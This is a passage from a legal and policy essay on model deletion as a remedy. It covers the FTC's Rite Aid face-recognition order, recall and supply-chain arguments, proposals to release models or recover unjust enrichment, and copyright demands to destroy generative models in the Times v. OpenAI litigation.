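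Her main example of the change is the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleged that Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from poor pictures. Software from two outside vendors compared these pictures with customers' faces. When a match scored high enough, the software alerted employees, who might order the customer to leave or call the police. It raised thousands of false alarms, and one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores. In another incident, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Frazier and Lee (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, treat the alleged wrong as unfair use of the technology rather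 than unlawful collection of data.

The deletion clause still depended on where the data came from. It covered the program's photos and videos of customers and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" (order quoted in Wilf-Townsend). Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete such material. The clause therefore covered the watchlist, and probably the numerical descriptions of faces that recognition software computes from pictures. It would cover the vendors' recognition models only if the vendors had trained them on Rite Aid's pictures. The complaint describes the pictures as a list for comparison, which is different from training data, and the vendors presumably had working software before Rite Aid hired them.

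The clause may therefore not have required Rite Aid to delete the models that produced the false alarms. Another part of the settlement addressed the harm more directly by barring Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The case supports Lee's claim that the FTC had begun to order deletion in response to harmful uses, but it is not a clear example of an order to delete the harmful model itself.

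An order aimed at harmful use would have to name the system that did the harm, regardless of its training data, and might also have to bar the company from rebuilding it. A replacement trained on lawful data cures a data-based violation, but it does not help the customers it misidentifies if it makes the same facial recognition errors.

### Recalls and the supply chain

Lee compares use-based disgorgement with a product recall. According to Kaminski, a recall requires a pattern of hazardous defects in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, but not proof that the maker intended harm or did anything wrong. Regulators can begin with warning labels or minor repairs and go as far as making the seller stop production and offer refunds. The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

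The comparison changes what proportionality means, because the share of a model's value that came from unlawful data has little bearing on whether the model is dangerous. The first step of Wilf-Townsend's test is therefore of little use here, but his questions about continuing harm and milder alternatives are much more useful. In Rite Aid's case, for instance, better pictures and a stricter threshold for alerts might have reduced the false alarms without deletion. The FTC also required the company to adopt safeguards for any later biometric system and to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control, which resembles Lee's graduated approach. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide to remedies for harms from social media and chatbots, likewise lists "data deletion and disgorgement" alongside measures such as safer default settings.

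Lee's other criticism applies to both kinds of deletion. In Kaminski's account, Lee objects that deletion often has little effect on the actual wrongdoer and may fall disproportionately on innocent firms. For example, one company might collect pictures unlawfully and sell them to a second, which uses them to train a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt). A hospital supplier might then build a diagnostic tool on that model. If a court orders the second company to delete the model, the supplier may lose its product while the company that collected the pictures keeps the money from selling them. Lee would still allow deletion if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

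The Everalbum order did reach the wrongdoer, because the company collected the pictures and trained the models itself. The criticism has more force for foundation models, which many unrelated firms may depend on. But a rule that protected every later user would reward developers for putting unlawful models into as many products as possible before regulators noticed. The risk of losing a model may also lead buyers to ask where its data came from, and Hutson and Winters count that kind of accountability for datasets among the benefits of deletion. A court could limit the harm to innocent customers by giving them time to find a replacement before the developer must delete the model, while barring the developer from taking new customers.

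### Releasing the model instead

Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects to destroying the model at all. He points out that the securities regulator doesn't destroy the illegal profits it makes traders give up. He thinks deletion harms the public twice, first through the violation and then through the loss of whatever useful knowledge came from it. He proposes that the FTC make the company release the algorithm and supporting materials to the public, or at least to nonprofits and government agencies. The company could keep using its algorithm, but its competitors could use it too.

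Straub thinks releasing a model could deter companies more than deleting it. A company whose model is deleted can build another with what its employees remember, and may regain its lead, but it cannot take back what competitors have learned from a released model. Release would also avoid giving an advantage to foreign firms that hold copies of the model beyond the FTC's reach.

His plan is attractive when a model is useful and reveals little about anyone. He also anticipates part of the privacy problem by having companies remove personal details from the data before release. If they could not, the data would stay restricted, perhaps to researchers who agreed to conditions. He thinks the algorithm itself could generally still be released to the public.

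That assumption is unsafe for many models. Wilf-Townsend cites work from later in 2023 in which researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT. Language models have also disclosed names and addresses from their training data, and models' inferences can expose people who were never in that data. Releasing Everalbum's models would have let anyone use face recognition built from its users' private pictures, and no later order could have recalled the copies. Giving the model only to vetted researchers would reduce the danger, but Straub's punishment depends on competitors getting it.

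## Whether the remedy should reach generative AI trained on scraped data

Developers of generative AI get much of their training data by scraping, which is using software to copy web pages automatically. OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it used a filtered version of an index of billions of web pages compiled by the nonprofit Common Crawl, along with datasets it built from other websites. Some of the pages were news articles, and OpenAI is defending its use of them in court against *The New York Times* and other publishers.

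The argument for extending Slaughter's remedy to generative AI models trained on scraped data is that the developers took the data without permission, and most of its value to them now lies in the models' weights. On this view, OpenAI should have to give up models it built from other people's articles, just as Everalbum had to give up models it built from its customers' photographs.

The weak point in applying Slaughter's proposal to scraped data is its premise that companies collected the data illegally, because taking data without permission is not always illegal.

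### Whether scraping and training are illegal

In the United States, copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and AI developers rely on the exception for fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI argues that training has a new purpose because it extracts facts and language patterns from text that journalists wrote for people to read. The Times answers that OpenAI copied its articles to build commercial substitutes.

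Courts have not settled the question. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times says its own case differs because the authors in those cases did not show that the models' outputs competed with their books.

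On September 29, 2026, in the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the company had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges expressly said this was not a generative AI case. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by a group that represents copyright owners, expects the reasoning to spread. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Ross was building a rival to the product it had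 copied from, which may be enough to reconcile the ruling with the two from California.

*Bartz* also shows that a court can judge collection and training differently. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Slaughter's premise, by contrast, would condemn any model trained on the pirated books, because the company collected them illegally. Other judges may disagree with Alsup, but the appeals court that covers California will not consider the issue soon. Copyhype (2026) reports that the judge in *Kadrey* refused to allow an early appeal on whether a later fair use can excuse copying from pirate sites.

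### Scraping as an unfair practice

The FTC does not enforce copyright, so it would need another ground for calling scraping illegal. One possibility is the ban on unfair practices, which Slaughter and her colleagues thought could cover secretly collecting "any sensitive data" to feed an algorithm. They cited the FTC's 2017 complaint against VIZIO, whose televisions tracked what their owners watched.

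The FTC has already used its unfairness power against data brokers that most people in their files have never heard of, so it could also protect people who have never dealt with an AI developer. But it would have to meet each part of the legal test. People can seldom avoid a scraper they don't know about, especially if someone else posted the information. Substantial injury is harder to show, since training on one forum post among trillions of words rarely does its author measurable harm. The developer would also point to the model's benefits to users.

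The words "secretly" and "sensitive" narrow the suggestion further. A public blog post is neither secret nor, usually, sensitive. Leaked medical records and pictures of children are much stronger cases, and large scrapes may well contain some of both. The unfairness argument is therefore stronger against a company that scrapes faces to build a face-recognition tool than against one whose language model was trained on some sensitive pages among billions of others.

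A company's data practices can violate a specific statute even when it is unclear whether they violate a general ban on unfairness. Texas requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers, such as the geometry of a face, for a commercial purpose. The law protects anyone whose face a company captures, including people who are not its customers. Texas sued Meta under this law over face recognition on Facebook and, as Wilf-Townsend notes, asked for model deletion. The state settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024, so no court ruled on the request. The case did not involve generative AI, but a similar claim could apply to a developer that extracts face data from scraped pictures.

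### Destruction under the Copyright Act

Copyright owners have a more direct route, because Congress has already made destruction a remedy for infringement. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, counted 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies in February 2024 and found that the plaintiffs in four explicitly asked for the destruction of models. The best known complaint came from the Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times has since dropped some claims, but in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) it still demands the destruction of all GPT or other language models and training sets "that incorporate Times Works."

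The demand rests on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act. Under that section, a court that gives final judgment for a copyright owner may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which" such copies may be reproduced. These articles were traditionally things like printing plates and film negatives.

A training set is the easy case because, if OpenAI had no right to copy the articles, its stored files of them are infringing copies. A model contains weights instead of readable articles, so the Times needs a further argument and has two.

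The first argument is that the model is itself a copy. The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. The plaintiff must therefore show that the weights hold recognisable expression from a particular work. The natural evidence is extraction. If a model is given the opening line of an article and continues it word for word for several paragraphs, the continuation must have come from the weights. It matters little that no ordinary reader would use such a prompt, because an object can be a copy even if it is hard to access.

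The second argument is that the model is a means of making copies. The plaintiff needs evidence that the model can produce infringing text or pictures when people use it, so the developer's filters are relevant. This argument can succeed even if the model never trained on the work in question, as CommonCanvas's pictures of Mickey Mouse illustrate.

### The evidence of memorisation

In its brief, OpenAI describes several tests that its own expert and the publishers' experts carried out.

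| Who tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompted models about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected over 68,000 outputs | No reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | Tried to force out 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
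| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Used over 250 million prompts, some on models not open to the public | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and under 4.4% of each on average |

The first two tests mainly concern whether people ordinarily use ChatGPT to make copies. A rate of 24 in 20 million is about one conversation in 830,000, which suggests that they rarely do. But the rate partly reflects OpenAI's safeguards, because a model can hold text that a filter stops it from showing. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against such copying. Those logs should be better evidence of what the models do without the filter.

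The last two tests bear on whether the models contain copies, and both sides can use them. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so if 2.6% of them were partly recoverable, that would be about 280,000 articles. Yet 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is only 44 words, and a court might consider a fragment that short not to infringe. But 4.4% is an average, so the models could still reproduce a few articles at length, and those would be the publishers' best evidence.

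Two European courts reached opposite conclusions about model weights within a week of each other in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the lyrics almost unchanged. The courts applied different laws to different evidence, and their results are compatible if a model contains copies of some works but not others. Neither court ordered a model destroyed. The Munich court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, which it might do by removing them or retraining.

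Which of the two arguments a court accepts also affects which remedy fits. If the weights are an infringing copy, a filter leaves the copy in place. If the model is only a means of making copies, a good filter may stop the infringement, and a judge could order one as a "reasonable disposition" short of destruction.

Some of the copying in the Times case may not involve the model's weights, because ChatGPT can also fetch current web pages and use them in its answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told the court that training was likely fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers likely was not. If the judge agreed, the obvious remedy would be to change how ChatGPT uses the pages it fetches rather than delete the model.

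### Whether a judge should order it

Section 503(b) permits courts to order the destruction of a model that falls within it, but does not require them to. Wilf-Townsend explains that courts apply the four-part test for permanent injunctions. They ask whether the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate compensation, and whether the balance of hardships and the public interest support the order.

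The Times says ChatGPT threatens to injure it by diverting readers and so reducing its income from subscriptions, advertising and licences. Lost visits are hard to count, which helps the claim that the injury is irreparable. But the Times also says its licences earn millions of dollars a year, which suggests that its articles have a market price. OpenAI says that its economist found no effect on visits to the publishers' websites, and that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025.

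Damages are also easier to obtain here than in most privacy cases. A copyright owner can usually choose statutory damages, which start at $750 for each infringed work and require no proof of loss. For 10.8 million works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, though the total could be far lower if the court treated each day's newspaper as a single work. Sums that large make it hard to argue that only deletion could compensate the publishers. The better argument for an injunction is that damages for past copying do not stop future copying, and the publishers should not have to keep suing.

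Deletion would cause OpenAI severe hardship, which would extend to the more than a billion people the company says use its models. The public interest is contested. In a brief on fair use, the Justice Department argued that the public benefit of training outweighs competitive harm to publishers, and OpenAI could make the same argument against deletion. The Times can reply that the public also needs journalism, which someone has to pay for.

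On this evidence, a judge who ruled for the Times would probably prefer damages and limits on outputs to destroying the models. Wilf-Townsend (2024) went further in *Ordering Model Deletion*, writing that deletion in this case would likely be disproportionate and contrary to law. In his 2025 article he was more cautious, allowing that deletion might be justified if OpenAI had violated copyright in "huge portions" of its training data.

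In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The court had not ruled when Rijo wrote on November 2, and Axios expects any trial in 2027. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend published in 2025, and none of the later rulings described here ordered a generative model deleted.

### Small claimants and large threats

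A demand for deletion can be valuable even to a plaintiff who doesn't want the model destroyed. Wilf-Townsend warns that if any unlawful data were enough to require deleting a whole model, anyone with a claim over a few pages could threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion, an author's claim is worth $5,000, and the chance of a deletion order is 1%. The developer's expected loss from deletion is $10 million, so it might reasonably pay the author many times the claim's value. An agency might hold back in such a case, but a private plaintiff has little reason to.

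After losing, the developer can also offer to pay the plaintiff not to enforce the deletion order. Wilf-Townsend thinks such a deal is reasonable when most of the model's value comes from violating the plaintiff's rights. Because of this option, a deletion order in a private case need not destroy a useful model. The FTC has no comparable option because it could hardly sell a company permission to keep profiting from a violation.

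His warning applies less to copyright than to a rule like the FTC's. Under the four-part test, someone who wrote a few pages has almost no chance of getting a deletion order, and a developer with competent lawyers would know that. The threat becomes serious only if courts start ordering deletion automatically.

A court weighing one blogger's posts against a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would favour the model's owner, but Wilf-Townsend accepts that the combined interests of everyone in the blogger's position might change the result. He favours class actions for such claims because they have safeguards to ensure that absent class members are properly represented.

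The *Bartz* class action settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated library files but did not have to delete any model. The settlement is similar in form to the 2019 settlements with Google and Facebook that Chopra opposed, but the plaintiffs had little basis for demanding more because Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful.

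### Payment instead of deletion

Unjust enrichment is a legal claim for the return of a benefit that someone gained unfairly at another's expense. In *Unjust Enrichment as a Remedy for AI's Unauthorised Use of Protected Data* (2026), Yangzi Li and Jyh-An Lee (not the Tiffany Li and Christina Lee discussed earlier) propose applying it to generative AI. They would focus on recovering the benefit rather than proving wrongful conduct, which they think would reconcile the interests of data owners and developers.

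The proposal keeps Slaughter's idea that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use, and it avoids destroying a model to recover a small gain. It may also help where deletion cannot, such as when copies of an open-weight model are already circulating. But a court would still have to decide why the benefit was unjust. If training is fair use, a developer will say that it was entitled to everything it took.

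Measuring the benefit is difficult too. If a developer made $10 billion from a model and the court divided the money by quantity of text, the complete works of Shakespeare, at one part in 11 million of the text, would account for about $900. A developer that has spent more on computing than it has earned may have no net profit to divide. A court could instead charge the licence fee the developer avoided paying. That fee is easier to estimate for a newspaper that already sells licences than for someone who once posted on a forum.

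American plaintiffs face a further obstacle because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are copyright claims under another name. In April 2025, the court dismissed the Times's state-law claim that OpenAI had misappropriated its work. Unjust enrichment may therefore be more useful for personal data, which copyright usually does not protect, or in other countries.
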